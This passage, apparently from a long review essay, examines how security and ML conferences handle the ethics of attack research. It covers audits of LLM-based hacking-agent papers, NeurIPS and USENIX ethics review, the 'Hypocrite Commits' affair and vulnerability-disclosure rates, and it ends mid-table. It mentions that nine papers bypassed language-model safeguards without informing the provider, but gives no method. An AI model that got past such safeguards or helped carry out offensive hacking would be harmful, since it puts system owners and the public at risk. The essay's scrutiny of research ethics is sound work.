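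The share of papers with usable code fell over the same period, from 19 of 25 to 32 of 55. A general decline in sharing code fits these numbers better than a new caution about attacks. The share fell about as much among papers that offer only a defence (from five of eight to 10 of 22) as among attack papers (from 14 of 17 to 22 of 33), and authors have much less reason to hide a defence.

### Papers on hacking agents

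Happe and Cito studied papers about prototypes that use a language model to carry out some or all of a penetration test, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. They scored every paper on eleven points, marking each point explicit, partial, absent or not applicable. To check their scores, they had two language models apply the same codebook, then reviewed the disagreements themselves.

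Some of the points concern the text: whether it has an ethics section, whom it identifies as affected, how it weighs harms and benefits, and whether it recognises dual use. Others cover precautions during the experiment. The points that matter most here concern publication, including disclosure, the release of artefacts and advice to defenders.

| Point coded | What Happe and Cito found in the 54 papers |
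|---|---|
| Ethics section | 37% have a titled section; another 31% discuss ethics elsewhere |
| People affected | 56% name at least two groups and how they benefit; 31% include attackers |
| Harms and benefits | 44% state both; 7% weigh them and give an explicit decision |
| Dual use | 57% recognise it (31 papers) |
| Protection of the test environment | 91% |
| Approval by an ethics board | No documented involvement in nine cases where it may have applied |
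| New vulnerabilities | One paper reports some, and its authors disclosed them |
| Safeguard bypasses | Nine papers used one; none mentions reporting it to the model's provider |
| Artefacts | 50% release code or prompts (27 papers) |
| Advice to defenders | 7% give specific advice; about a third do if general advice counts |

Thirty-one papers recognised dual use, but only eight (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure. Happe and Cito call this a gap of four to one between recognition and mitigation. The first count is more lenient than the second, because it includes papers that only partially mention dual use, while the second excludes general advice such as keeping systems well configured. Including that advice raises the second count to 18 and shrinks the gap to less than two to one.

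Happe and Cito also calculated the gap on the most generous assumptions: that everyone who withheld artefacts did so for safety, and that everyone who isolated their test network was thinking of misuse. The gap then falls to 52 papers against 38, or about 1.4 to one. A gap therefore remains under any count, but four to one is the upper end.

The eight countermeasures are also of two different kinds. Four teams gave defenders specific advice and released their artefacts. The other four withheld their artefacts or made access conditional, citing safety. If only help for defenders counts, the figure is four papers in 54. Another 23 teams withheld both code and prompts without citing safety. Some may have been cautious, but others may have had a product to protect or code too untidy to share.

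Papers that recognised dual use were more likely to suggest countermeasures. Of these 31 papers, 52% offered at least general advice to defenders, compared with 9% of the others, and chance would very rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.001). For concrete measures the figures were 23% and 4%, a difference that chance could more easily explain (p = 0.12). Most of the papers that recognised dual use and gave advice kept it general, and 15 of the 31 reported no countermeasure at all.

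The record on safeguard bypasses is worse. In nine papers, researchers got a model to do things it would normally refuse, and none of the nine mentions telling the developer. Three other papers avoided the problem by using models with weaker safeguards. Some people in the field did know whom to contact, since researchers on three papers notified developers about dangerous capabilities they had seen in testing. Happe and Cito think researchers regard a bypass as a by-product of getting the agent running, not as a finding worth reporting. The habit goes back to the two papers from which Happe and Cito began their search for preprints, one of which they wrote themselves.

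More charitably, the developer may already have known about the trick, particularly if it was a simple change of wording, or some authors may have sent a report without mentioning it in the paper. Happe and Cito treat such an omission as a gap in reporting, not as proof of misconduct. Still, authors have good reason to mention a responsible act that takes one sentence to describe, so probably few of the nine did it without saying so.

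### Do authors who name misuse hold back?

Happe and Cito's figures suggest that authors who recognised dual use released more than those who didn't, which is the opposite of what we would expect if thinking about misuse made authors more cautious.

| | Released code or prompts | Withheld both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised dual use | 19 | 12 | 31 |
| Did not recognise it | 8 | 15 | 23 |
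| Total | 27 | 27 | 54 |

Authors who recognised dual use released artefacts in 61% of cases, compared with 35% for those who didn't. With so few papers, this difference could be due to chance, so the table alone doesn't establish that authors who recognise dual use release more. Fisher's exact test, which suits small tables, gives a p-value of about 0.10, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear roughly one time in ten if recognition and release were unrelated. The true difference could plausibly be anything from zero to nearly 50 percentage points.

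Lent and colleagues' appendix covers the same question in a different set of papers. Of the 30 papers that name misuse, 23 have usable public code (77%), compared with 28 of the other 50 (56%). That result is about as weak as the first (p = 0.09), but the two are stronger together because they point in the same direction. A test that compares papers only within each audit and then combines the results gives a p-value of about 0.01. That value is probably too low, because the test treats every paper as independent, although some come from the same group, and because someone had already noticed the pattern in the first table.

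The mix of papers in each sample also matters. In the language-technology audit, attack papers name misuse and share code more often than defence papers do, which could make naming and sharing look linked when they aren't. This doesn't explain the whole link, since among attack papers alone, 20 of the 23 that name misuse share code, compared with 16 of the 27 that don't. In the audit of hacking agents, five of the 54 papers come from Happe and Cito's own group. At least three of those discuss misuse and publish their code, and without them the 61% would be 57%.

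If the link between discussing misuse and releasing artefacts is real, it could arise without carelessness or bad faith. The decision to release may well come first, since a team that plans to publish a working tool has more to justify and so writes about misuse, while a team that keeps its code private feels less need to. Openness may also be a habit, with the same people documenting their risks and sharing their code. The type of publication could also play a part, because both artefact releases and discussions of harm were more common in this audit for preprints than for peer-reviewed papers.

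The two audits are evidence against the hope behind impact statements, that authors who describe a danger will then withhold something. Neither sample shows any sign of this. A few teams certainly did withhold something for that reason, but too few to affect the totals.

The group that deserves the most concern is the eight teams that released code or prompts for a hacking agent without recognising dual use. None of them offered defenders even general advice.

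### The case for releasing attack code

This is a failing only if release does more harm than good, and the two audits disagree about that. Lent and colleagues count missing code as a shortcoming because they think public disclosure should normally include the means to reproduce the attack, whereas Happe and Cito count deliberate withholding as a countermeasure.

Lent and colleagues argue that defenders are busy with alerts, incidents and maintenance, and have little time to rebuild an attack from a written description to test their own systems, whereas criminals will make the time. Keeping the code private therefore delays criminals by a few days or weeks, but defenders may never test at all. Security researchers have also long objected to relying on secrecy, because it is hard to maintain and encourages people to feel safer than they are.

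*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) cites two theories of how disclosure affects security. The legal scholar Swire argued that publishing software code helps defenders more than attackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and open discussion leads programmers to fix them. Shapiro and Siegel argued that the effect of disclosure depends on how likely attackers are to have the knowledge already, and on whether the government can use openness to find and fix weaknesses.

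Swire's argument is weaker when nobody can fix the flaw. A software company can send its customers a patch, but the owner of an old language model may be unable to help people who have already downloaded it. Publishing the attack then has some value because it informs users of the risk, but it doesn't lead to the repair that is supposed to make openness worthwhile.

Most prototype hacking agents automate well-known attacks, so attackers learn no new technique from them. Happe and Cito audited 15 prototypes in a smaller study (*On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, 2025) and, partly for this reason, compared them to ordinary security tools, which the industry has long published as open source. They leaned towards transparency and thought the right response to an agent's autonomy was to keep a human in charge of it rather than keep the tool secret.

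Their position has since changed. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, point out that human approval only stops well-meaning users from causing accidents, since an attacker can approve the attack. They expect the technology to favour attackers in the short term, even if it later gives small organisations security testing they can't afford today. When a project develops attack and defence together, they now recommend controlling access to the attacking part. Attackers can immediately use the cheap labour an agent provides and the lower skill it requires, while defenders benefit only after finding staff to run the agent and repair what it finds.

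Authors have often argued that their prototype is too weak to be dangerous, a claim made for three of the 15 prototypes in the 2025 audit. In one case, the researchers reported that their system had fully succeeded in five of ten simulated networks and at least partly succeeded in nine, then wrote in the ethics section that its small range of capabilities limited the harm it could do. Even an honest claim of weakness can become outdated as language models improve. According to Happe and colleagues, the success rate of Cochise, a prototype by Happe and Cito, rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with a newer generation of models.

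Attackers have used openly available tools of this kind. Happe and colleagues cite an attack on Thailand's finance ministry carried out by an open-source agent. In November 2026, Sabin's *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* reported that widely available AI tools were helping attackers breach corporate networks within hours. That month the security company ThreatBook withdrew the open-source version of its penetration-testing tool CyberStrikeAI after attackers had abused it, but independent copies remained online, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). Neither CyberStrikeAI nor the agent used in Thailand is among the 54 prototypes, so these cases show that openly released tools can be abused, but not that academic papers have caused such abuse.

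There is, however, good evidence that defenders gain from AI that can find and exploit flaws. Happe and colleagues cite Mozilla's account of using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla counted 423 security fixes for its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. Anthropic had restricted access to that model, so Mozilla's experience supports giving attack tools to defenders but doesn't show whether everyone else needs them too.

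### Why the 2026 rules may leave the gap open

A comparison of papers on hacking agents gives no support to the idea that peer review makes research more careful or screens out irresponsible work. Happe and Cito compared 35 peer-reviewed papers with 19 preprints and found that the preprints discussed ethics, harms and dual use about one and a half times as often. Every paper that reported coordinated disclosure, involvement of an ethics board or conditions on access was a preprint. The preprints also made code or prompts public more often (68% compared with 40%). Safeguard bypasses or models with weakened safeguards appeared in 21% of the preprints and 23% of the peer-reviewed papers. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they don't show that preprints are better.

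The ethics rules of the leading conferences are not to blame either, because hardly any of these papers were subject to them. Only two of the 35 peer-reviewed papers appeared at any of the six security venues whose 2026 rules Happe and Cito examined, one at USENIX Security in 2024 and the other at ACM AsiaCCS in 2025. The rest came out in journals and at smaller or more general conferences.

Happe and Cito therefore treat their results as a baseline for the field before the 2026 rules. Most of the papers would not have complied with those rules. For example, only 37% had the titled ethics section that USENIX and IEEE S&P required that year. Such a section is easy to add, and Happe and Cito expect that authors will add it but that the gap between recognising misuse and doing something about it will remain.

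The rules seldom require authors to act on the risks they name. An author can satisfy most of them by describing who might suffer harm and how, which many already do. An agent tested on an isolated network, with no human participants, does not usually trigger an ethics review, however dangerous it might be elsewhere. The duty to disclose vulnerabilities seldom applies to a prototype that uses known attacks. Happe and colleagues explain this last point by comparing an agent with a program written to exploit one particular flaw. Whoever writes such a program can warn the owner of the affected system and wait for a patch. With a general-purpose agent, there is no particular owner to warn, and no patch would make the agent safe to release.

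Happe and Cito would rather have conferences ask authors what concrete steps prevent misuse and what remaining harm they accept. They want rules that explicitly cover disclosure, including of safeguard bypasses, and advice to defenders.

Their prediction may be too pessimistic about the strictest rule, USENIX's 2026 requirement that authors defend the decision to publish. Only 7% of the audited papers came close to doing that, and a determined reviewer could have used the requirement to press for more. But USENIX's 2027 call only encourages authors to include an ethics appendix. Even a perfect rule at all six venues would have reached only two of the 35 peer-reviewed papers, plus any preprints later submitted to those venues.

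## How do reviewers and ethics committees enforce the rules?

USENIX has probably rejected more than a hundred papers in a single round for lacking a required ethics section, which takes a minute to check. Conferences have rejected very few papers for irresponsible conduct, which someone first has to notice and specialists then need time to judge.

### A flagged paper at NeurIPS

NeurIPS expanded its ethics review in 2021, and the people who ran it described the process in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021). A paper entered ethics review when an ordinary reviewer or an area chair ticked a box on the review form. Reviewers could also select the expertise needed from a list that included discrimination, legal compliance, and privacy and security. An algorithm then assigned two ethics reviewers from a pool of 105, many from outside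 machine learning. These two commented on the paper, recommended changes and joined the discussion with the authors and the other reviewers.

For most papers, the area chair weighed the ethics reviews alongside the scientific ones. If the concerns were serious, the ethics and programme chairs took over and could accept the paper, accept it on condition that the authors made certain changes, or reject it. The 2021 chairs dropped the previous year's filter for technical quality because they wanted the process to be "educational, not prohibitive" and thought researchers who submitted weak papers could learn from it too.

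The process depended on reviewers flagging the right papers, but they did so inconsistently. They flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, and in 97% of those cases only one reviewer had flagged the paper. That year NeurIPS also sent 882 papers to two independent committees to see how consistent its decisions were. Reviewers in one committee flagged 23 papers and those in the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. The other 39 would have escaped ethics review if only the committee that didn't flag them had read them.

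The ethics reviewers also often disagreed. When two of them reviewed the same paper, both found an ethical issue in 39% of cases, neither did in 35%, and they disagreed in 26%. Some reviewers had flagged papers because they disliked them, for example because the results were badly presented. The lower acceptance rate of flagged papers (16%, compared with 25.6% overall) is therefore hard to interpret as a penalty for poor ethics.

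Bengio and colleagues report that one of the most common problems was authors attacking publicly deployed systems without adequately telling those responsible before publication. This problem is specific to attack research, and the form had no category for it. The closest category, "privacy and security", gave consent as its example. Late in the process, the chairs searched the submissions for retracted datasets and for work on surveillance or on generating faces and voices, and found papers that reviewers had missed. They mention no such search for undisclosed attacks, which would have been harder because "attack" is such a common word in the field. Hantke and colleagues tried to build a list of keywords to identify attack research in security papers, but gave up because the term covered too many topics.

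### What ethics reviewers asked for

Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) studied the same conference from the outside in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*. They first looked at what authors wrote once NeurIPS encouraged them to discuss social harm but no longer required it. A program searched the accepted papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a statement in 768 of them, or 33%. Nearly every paper had one the year before. The researchers read a dozen of the papers without a match and found no discussion the program had missed, so most authors do seem to have stopped writing about impact. Those who continued wrote a little less, with a median of 113 words in the main text.

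Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 statements. Thirty-three (14%) mentioned malicious users. Twenty-six (11%) proposed a way to reduce a harm, and only five (2%) described one that the authors had already put into practice. Liu and colleagues also examined whether authors thought they had any control over the harm. They found that mentioning malicious users often had the opposite effect to the one NeurIPS presumably wanted, because authors could blame the harm on a bad person whom nobody can stop and conclude that there was nothing for them to do. Other authors left the problem to practitioners or future research, or said that their whole subfield shared it.

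The study also included all 96 public ethics reviews, covering 50 papers. The papers were all the accepted ones that had gone through ethics review, plus a few rejected ones whose authors had agreed to release their reviews. Another 215 rejected papers remained private, so the sample is much more informative about accepted papers than rejected ones.

| What Liu and colleagues found | Number of the 96 ethics reviews |
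|---|---|
| Recommends adding material to the paper | 64 (67%) |
| Recommends identifying or discussing an issue | 49 (51%) |
| Recommends steps towards reducing harm | 26 (27%) |
| Raises a breach of policy, such as missing documents on ethical approval | 21 (22%) |
| Treats the issue as part of a wider problem in the field | 14 (15%) |
| Recommends removing material | 6 (6%) |

Ethics reviewers mostly asked authors to add text. Even authors who followed every recommendation would often only have described the risk better, which is the weakest of the five outcomes a rule could produce.

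A few reviews of attack papers went further. One reviewer of a privacy attack paper wrote that the authors should ideally have had a defence ready when they demonstrated the problem, and otherwise should discuss possible protections more fully. Another asked authors to remove an example attack. But a reviewer of an image generation paper argued that possible misuse should not prevent acceptance because it wasn't unique to that method. By that argument, possible misuse would almost never prevent an attack paper from being accepted, since few attacks are the first of their kind. Other reviewers rejected the argument and told authors to address the problem even though other methods shared it.

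Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews and accepted at least some of the suggestions each time. For example, one team whose paper was relevant to model extraction, which means reconstructing a private model from its answers, agreed that the dangers were "very real" and promised to discuss them and suggest ways to reduce them. But Liu and colleagues recorded such promises without checking them against the final papers. NeurIPS checked only the eight papers it had accepted conditionally. If 16% of the 265 flagged papers were accepted, about 34 besides those eight got in without anyone having to confirm that their authors had kept their promises.

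Authors also seem to have engaged more when their papers had a better chance of acceptance. They could see their scientific scores before the ethics reviews arrived. Across the whole conference they replied to 31% of ethics reviews, compared with 58% in the public sample, where most papers were accepted. An author who expects a rejection has little reason to argue about ethics, so the educational effect the chairs hoped for was probably least likely to reach the authors for whom they had widened the process.

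### The Linux kernel paper

Security conferences first set up ethics committees in 2022, the year after the affair over the paper "Hypocrite Commits" at IEEE S&P. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu wrote the paper to show that someone could hide a vulnerability in a small, apparently helpful change to open-source software.

According to the conference's own post-mortem, IEEE S&P (2021), all four reviewers recommended accepting the paper, which put it in the top 5% of submissions. One of them briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, but nobody followed it up. Partly because of the pandemic, the programme committee did not meet in person that year to go through each paper, and it did not discuss this one at its online meeting because the reviewers already agreed.

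The objections came in November 2020, when Wu and Lu posted the abstract on Twitter. Linderud, a security engineer, and Torres-Arias, an academic, asked the chairs to reconsider. They reported that members of the kernel's core team appeared never to have heard of the study. The chairs instead told Wu and Lu to ask their university's institutional review board whether they had experimented on human subjects. The board said they had not, and the chairs kept the paper. IEEE S&P later called this a mistake, because researchers should get such a ruling before they run an experiment.

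An unrelated project by the same group revived the dispute in April 2021, and this time the entire programme committee investigated. It concluded that the authors had given the review board too little detail and that the study violated the Menlo Report's principles. The developers had not consented, and researchers would have learned at least as much from an experiment on a simulated project, with far less risk. The committee also found that the evidence did not support the paper's main claims. Three of the changes contained bugs, but the kernel's developers had accepted none of them.

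The chairs were preparing a vote on retraction when Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper, writing that they had been wrong to study the kernel community without its consent. *An open letter to the Linux community* (University of Minnesota, 2021) says they didn't ask because the maintainers would have been on the lookout for the changes. Asking for consent does make it harder to test people's vigilance, but a review before the study could have considered this problem, and using a simulated project would have avoided it.

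For its next symposium, IEEE S&P promised a box on the submission form for authors to declare research on human subjects, a box on the review form for reviewers to flag any ethical concern, and a standing committee to examine every paper marked on either form. These changes were a good response to the failure that had just occurred but were less suited to attack research. The committee's members were to have a background in human-subjects research and related fields, and an author who had broken a language model's safeguards in a laboratory would have had no reason to tick the human-subjects box. Such a paper would reach the committee only if a reviewer flagged a concern about what would happen after publication.

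USENIX (2022) set up a committee that was better prepared to review attack research. Its 15 members, all drawn from the programme committee, included experts in disclosure and reverse engineering as well as human-subjects research. Two members examined each flagged paper, along with its reviews and the reviewers' discussion. If they found a problem, the whole committee advised on how to reduce it, and the authors could correct any factual errors.

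### Committees that advise and chairs who decide

Hantke and colleagues give the fullest account of how these systems developed. They analysed 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences, the oldest from 1998, and 37 review forms used since 2019. Between April 2025 and January 2026 they also interviewed ten senior members of the field, most of whom had chaired a programme or ethics committee, and ten junior researchers.

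Committee chairs said in interviews that one or two members typically read a flagged paper and question its authors through the submission system before the committee advises the programme chairs. IEEE S&P originally said its committee could reject papers itself, but none of the committees can do so now. ACM CCS has no central committee and leaves ethical questions to the chairs who run each subject track.

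Nine of the 20 interviewees connected the new procedures with "Hypocrite Commits". One senior researcher thought it had only been "a catalyst", and the calls for papers support this view. USENIX mentioned research ethics in its call as early as 2013, NDSS followed in 2015, and the other two conferences in 2017, but none of the calls mentioned the Menlo Report until 2022, ten years after its publication. Conferences were already interested in ethics before the scandal, but it probably hurried them into assigning someone to check for it.

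Interviewees mostly valued the committees, though junior researchers said they knew little about how the committees worked. Some worried that reviewers who focus on technical questions would fail to flag problematic papers, and one suggested that committees also examine a random sample of submissions. This would be especially useful for attack research because it wouldn't depend on a reviewer recognising the danger. It would also let conferences estimate how many problems reviewers overlook, which they can't do from flagged papers alone. Interviewees also liked the idea of bringing in outside experts, rating it 4.6 out of 5 on average. USENIX had already tried this in 2025 by pairing philosophers with technical members.

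Chairs sometimes publish a paper they have doubts about and attach a warning. USENIX (2023) did so for a paper whose experiments raised "significant ethical concerns", after asking every committee member without a conflict of interest for an opinion. Some interviewees thought such a notice discouraged imitation, while others thought authors would take it to mean that good results excuse bad conduct. One pointed out that preprints circulate without the notice. A warning is even weaker when the danger lies in the published method, since a notice on the first page doesn't stop readers from using it.

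### How many papers fail on ethical grounds

Conferences have published some counts of what happened to flagged papers, mostly for the years when ethics review was new.

| Conference | Papers sent to ethics review | Accepted with conditions | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 13, after a filter for technical quality | 7 | 4 |
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 265 (2.9% of submissions) | 8, all finally accepted | 1 |
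| NAACL 2021 | 143 in the main track (8%) | 7, of which 6 finally accepted | 1, after failing to meet its conditions |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 474 (4.4%) | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 502 (3.8%) | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| NeurIPS 2024–2026 | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |

Liu and colleagues write that NeurIPS could not reject a paper on ethical grounds alone until 2021. However, the 2020 chairs reported that four papers were rejected "because of ethical considerations" in a message quoted by the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2021). NeurIPS 2021 also rejected a paper partly for ethical reasons in its separate datasets track, which the table leaves out.

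Reviewers sometimes flag papers that have no apparent ethical issue, so a larger number of flags does not mean that more papers had problems. NeurIPS (2022) counted 500 flagged papers across its two tracks and found no apparent ethical issue in 153 of them. NeurIPS (2023) later gave a slightly lower total of 474 for the same year. At NAACL, the North American computational linguistics conference, the ethics chairs first filtered out papers that reviewers seemed to have flagged by mistake (NAACL 2021).

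Outright rejection on ethical grounds was rare in 2021. NeurIPS's main track rejected one paper out of more than 9,000, and NAACL rejected one out of about 1,800. Conditional acceptance was more common. Authors nearly always did what the chairs asked, and 14 of the 15 conditional papers at the two conferences were finally accepted. The conditions could be modest, though. According to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021), most concerned human subjects, approval by review boards, and whether the authors had respected websites' terms when collecting data. None of these would have required researchers publishing an attack to warn anyone.

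The security conferences' ethics committees are harder to assess. USENIX reported in 2022 that it had reviewed 1,414 submissions and accepted 256 papers, and that its reviewers had written 16,344 comments. It did not report how many papers its new ethics committee had examined or advised against.

### The USENIX rejections of 2025

USENIX Security 2025 was the first of the four leading security conferences to require an ethics section in every paper. Few authors already wrote one. Hantke and colleagues searched papers published at the four conferences from 2000 to 2024 for terms such as "ethical considerations" and "review board". These terms hardly appeared before 2010. In 2024, 22.3% of papers contained at least one, with the share ranging from 16.5% at ACM CCS to 28.3% at USENIX.

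The keyword count is a rough measure because it can't separate growing concern about ethics from growth in research on human users, a field where ethics sections were already standard. The list also contained no terms for disclosure, so the count would miss a paper whose authors had privately warned a vendor but used no ethics terms. Hantke and colleagues found no clear change in the trend after conferences first mentioned ethics in their calls for papers.

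Hantke and colleagues, citing the programme chairs' message in the proceedings, write that the new requirement surprised many authors and led to the rejection of over 20% of submissions in the first of the year's two cycles, primarily for missing ethics sections. According to figures from the same message, quoted in Doupé's *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (2025), USENIX administratively rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions (14.7%), with 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second.

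The two percentages are compatible. If 245 rejections made up over 20% of the first cycle, it had fewer than 1,225 submissions, about half the year's total. But the sentence Doupé quotes attributes the rejections to breaches of the submission policies in general, which also covered matters such as format. The number of rejections is well established, but the claim that most were for missing ethics sections depends on Hantke and colleagues' account.

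The instructions may have been part of the problem. In August 2024, shortly before the first deadline, USENIX (2024) listed an extra page for discussing ethics among the year's changes but did not describe the discussion as mandatory. A later version of the call did, and the submission instructions required an ethics section in every paper.

By the second cycle, as authors learned the rule, the rate of administrative rejection fell to about 9% or less by the same arithmetic, under half of what it had been. So a conference can get nearly everyone to write an ethics section within a few months if it refuses to read papers without one. This is faster and more certain than anything ethics reviewers have achieved. The threat works because it is easy to check whether a paper has the section, but that check does little to separate careful research from careless research. It would reject a harmless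 proof about encryption that lacked the section, and send on to reviewers a paper that released a dangerous tool but included a paragraph of platitudes.

USENIX asked reviewers to evaluate the ethics of every submission, including whether authors had disclosed vulnerabilities in time. Under its 2025 guidelines, researchers who foresaw a harm, went ahead anyway and then wrote about how others might avoid it had acted unethically, however good the discussion. An attack paper could therefore have a complete ethics section and still break the rules, but only a reviewer who read it closely would find out.

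The formal check is easier to defend than its critics allow. A committee member told Hantke and colleagues that the papers with the worst ethical problems come from authors who "don't realize that ethics is applicable". Such authors would never volunteer an ethics section, and a rule that requires one only when ethics applies depends on the judgement they lack. If their papers are rejected unread, they at least learn that the question applies to them. Whether that justified rejecting some 245 papers in one cycle depends on how their authors used the section when they later wrote it.

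### Reflection and copying

More than half of Hantke and colleagues' 20 interviewees said ethics sections helped them reflect on their research. One recalled thinking more about ethics for USENIX 2025 than for any other conference, and now uses that analysis as a starting point for new papers. Interviewees also liked analysing who a study might affect, because it helped them see where their work fitted into the world. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* teaches this method, which USENIX went on to require in 2026.

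But two of the junior researchers admitted to copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. A programme chair said "almost anyone I've talked to hates" the new rule, mostly because of the rejections. Another senior researcher compared it to strict password policies, which led people to reuse passwords and choose weaker ones. An author in a hurry will write a section without substance if the conference punishes missing sections but hardly ever punishes empty ones.

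We can't tell from these numbers how common either response is. Hantke and colleagues warn against generalising from 20 people, and those who agree to an hour's interview about research ethics probably care about it more than most. People also like to appear conscientious, so they are more likely to exaggerate their reflection than their copying. The true share of authors who copy is probably higher than two in 20, and may well have risen since the interviews because a language model can now produce a plausible ethics section in seconds.

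Both responses may be reasonable, depending on the paper. Six interviewees pointed out that some research, such as work on cryptography, raises few ethical questions, and authors in these areas often didn't know what to write. Copying a paragraph does little harm in such cases, but it is harmful when the paper describes a powerful attack. The researchers most likely to do this are those who haven't realised that their work is dangerous. A compulsory section ensures that they write something, but it can't make them think about the risks.

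Hantke and colleagues still recommend making the section mandatory, with clearly defined exceptions. They suggest that authors first answer four short questions from USENIX's 2026 guidelines, then certify whether they need to write more. This would save cryptographers some work. For attack research, the benefit would depend on whether anyone checks what authors certify, since an author who overlooks a danger can also answer the questions carelessly.

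The interviews are better evidence of how researchers think than of what they do. Interviewees noted that committees see a study only after it is finished, when researchers can still warn a developer or withhold code but can't redesign the experiment. One researcher now starts new projects from an old ethics analysis. This kind of case would matter most, but the interviews include only one.

### Papers that appear elsewhere

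A common objection to rejecting papers on ethical grounds is that the authors will publish elsewhere, and this does happen. One of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees had seen one of the four leading conferences reject a paper for ethical reasons and another accept it. A few interviewees wanted a joint committee partly for this reason, although others doubted that four separately managed conferences could run one.

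Two interviewees, one junior and one senior, largely dismissed the objection. They said that a paper at a lesser venue has "basically no impact" and counts for little when universities assess researchers. The junior researcher added that smaller conferences might eventually copy the leading ones, leaving authors with nowhere else to submit.

Their answer is convincing as a point about incentives. A researcher whose year of work is rejected by a leading conference has a strong reason to plan the next study differently, even if the paper is published elsewhere. A former programme chair said that if conferences never reject anyone for unethical behaviour, people who want to behave that way have no incentive to stop. This is also the best defence of rejection in cases like "Hypocrite Commits", where the developers had already been deceived before the paper was reviewed. Rejection could not have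 undone the deception, but it could have discouraged others from doing the same.

The answer is much weaker for the harm that an attack paper can do after publication, because attackers don't care how a university ranks the venue. They can get the method just as well from a preprint or a minor conference. A rejected attack could do more damage if it appears at a venue that doesn't ask whether the authors have warned anyone. One junior interviewee argued for publishing important results despite unethical methods, because many researchers could then work on a remedy instead of the authors alone. Most of the others disagreed, and the argument holds only if the remedy arrives before the misuse.

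Committees have more influence over attack research before they reject a paper than afterwards. Interviewees observed that authors can often make a missing disclosure while the paper is under review, but can't change how they treated a study's participants. Authors would surely rather notify a vendor than lose a chance to publish at a leading conference, and the record of conditional acceptances suggests that they will do what chairs ask when acceptance depends on it. But this pressure only works if a reviewer flags the paper, the flaw has an owner who can fix it, and the authors haven't already posted the attack online.

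## Did the rules cause any change in disclosure?

Committees can get some authors to warn a vendor, but we can't infer from this that authors now send more warnings than they would have without the rules. We can't infer it from the number of ethics sections either, because USENIX refused to review papers without one in 2025. Nearly every paper in that year's proceedings will therefore have one, whatever its authors did about the flaws they found. Hantke and colleagues ended their keyword count in 2024 for this reason. Writing about ethics was at least weak evidence of concern when it depended on authors' own motivation and perhaps a reviewer's request, but a compulsory section is evidence only that authors followed the instructions.

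Counting warnings to vendors would be a better measure, since a team has to do something beyond writing the paper. But a rise in warnings after 2025 wouldn't show that the rule caused it, because disclosure might have been rising anyway. Comparing USENIX with a venue that lacks the rule isn't enough by itself either, because the two may publish different kinds of research. Good evidence of cause would come from following the same kind of paper before and after the rule, at venues with and without it.

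### Disclosure before the compulsory sections

Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, provide the best baseline. They examined all 1,154 papers that the four leading security conferences published in 2024, when none of the four required every paper to discuss ethics. They checked by hand whether each paper discussed ethics and whether it mentioned disclosing a vulnerability.

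| Conference, 2024 | Papers | Discuss ethics | Mention disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE S&P | 269 | 75 (28%) | 54 (20%) |
| ACM CCS | 329 | 68 (21%) | 52 (16%) |
| NDSS | 140 | 29 (21%) | 33 (24%) |
| USENIX Security | 416 | 143 (34%) | 118 (28%) |
| Total | 1,154 | 315 (27%) | 257 (22%) |

At NDSS, more papers mentioned disclosure than discussed ethics. At least four papers there mentioned disclosure but included nothing the coders counted as ethics, so an audit limited to ethics sections will miss some disclosures.

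The 22% is a share of all papers in the proceedings, so it doesn't measure how many authors did their duty. Most of the 839 papers without an ethics discussion offered theory, proofs, system designs or detection methods and had no specific flaw to report. A study of the rule should count only papers that found a flaw in a system someone else maintains. Sri Ramulu and colleagues coded which papers discuss a vulnerability, but their published tables give only the number that mention disclosure.

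An earlier count, *Ethics of Computer Security and Privacy Research* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), covers 3,756 papers from ACM CCS, IEEE S&P and USENIX Security between 2010 and 2022. The researchers read the 963 papers that a keyword search found and confirmed that 819 (22% of the whole collection) discussed ethical concerns. Of these, 206 (5.5% of the collection) mentioned responsible disclosure. In 2024, the share of papers mentioning responsible disclosure at the same three conferences was 22%.

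Part of that difference comes from the methods. The 5.5% is an average over 13 years, and Li and colleagues looked for disclosure only within statements about ethics. But they found that disclosure had increased significantly at all three conferences during those years, so it was almost certainly rising well before USENIX made the ethics section compulsory. In a simple before-and-after comparison, any growth that would have happened anyway would look like an effect of the rule.

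Li and colleagues credit the conferences with raising awareness of ethics. They report that the share of papers addressing ethics jumped at IEEE S&P in the year its call for papers first mentioned the subject, and at USENIX and ACM CCS a year after theirs did. The share then fell, which they attribute to authors removing concerns that weren't essential.

This explanation is too flexible to be convincing. It allows a rise to come immediately or a year later, and a fall to follow, so almost any uneven upward trend would support it. The dates are also uncertain, since Li and colleagues date the first mention at ACM CCS to 2018 and Hantke and colleagues date it to 2017. There was also no comparison venue. Li and colleagues acknowledge that changes in subject matter affect the totals. The share of papers discussing ethics at IEEE S&P dropped suddenly in 2021, when they found no user studies there,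 and the share of USENIX papers on system security varied between 9% and 55%.

### Professional custom or written rules

Security researchers were warning vendors long before conferences asked them to, so they may do so more out of professional custom than because of any call for papers. *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research*, by Koch, Hartung and colleagues, offers a way to examine this by comparing 23 papers that looked for security vulnerabilities with 19 that looked for violations of privacy law, such as apps collecting data without valid consent. The papers appeared at ten security and privacy conferences between 2018 and 2025.

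| Reported disclosure | Security papers | Privacy papers |
|---|---|---|
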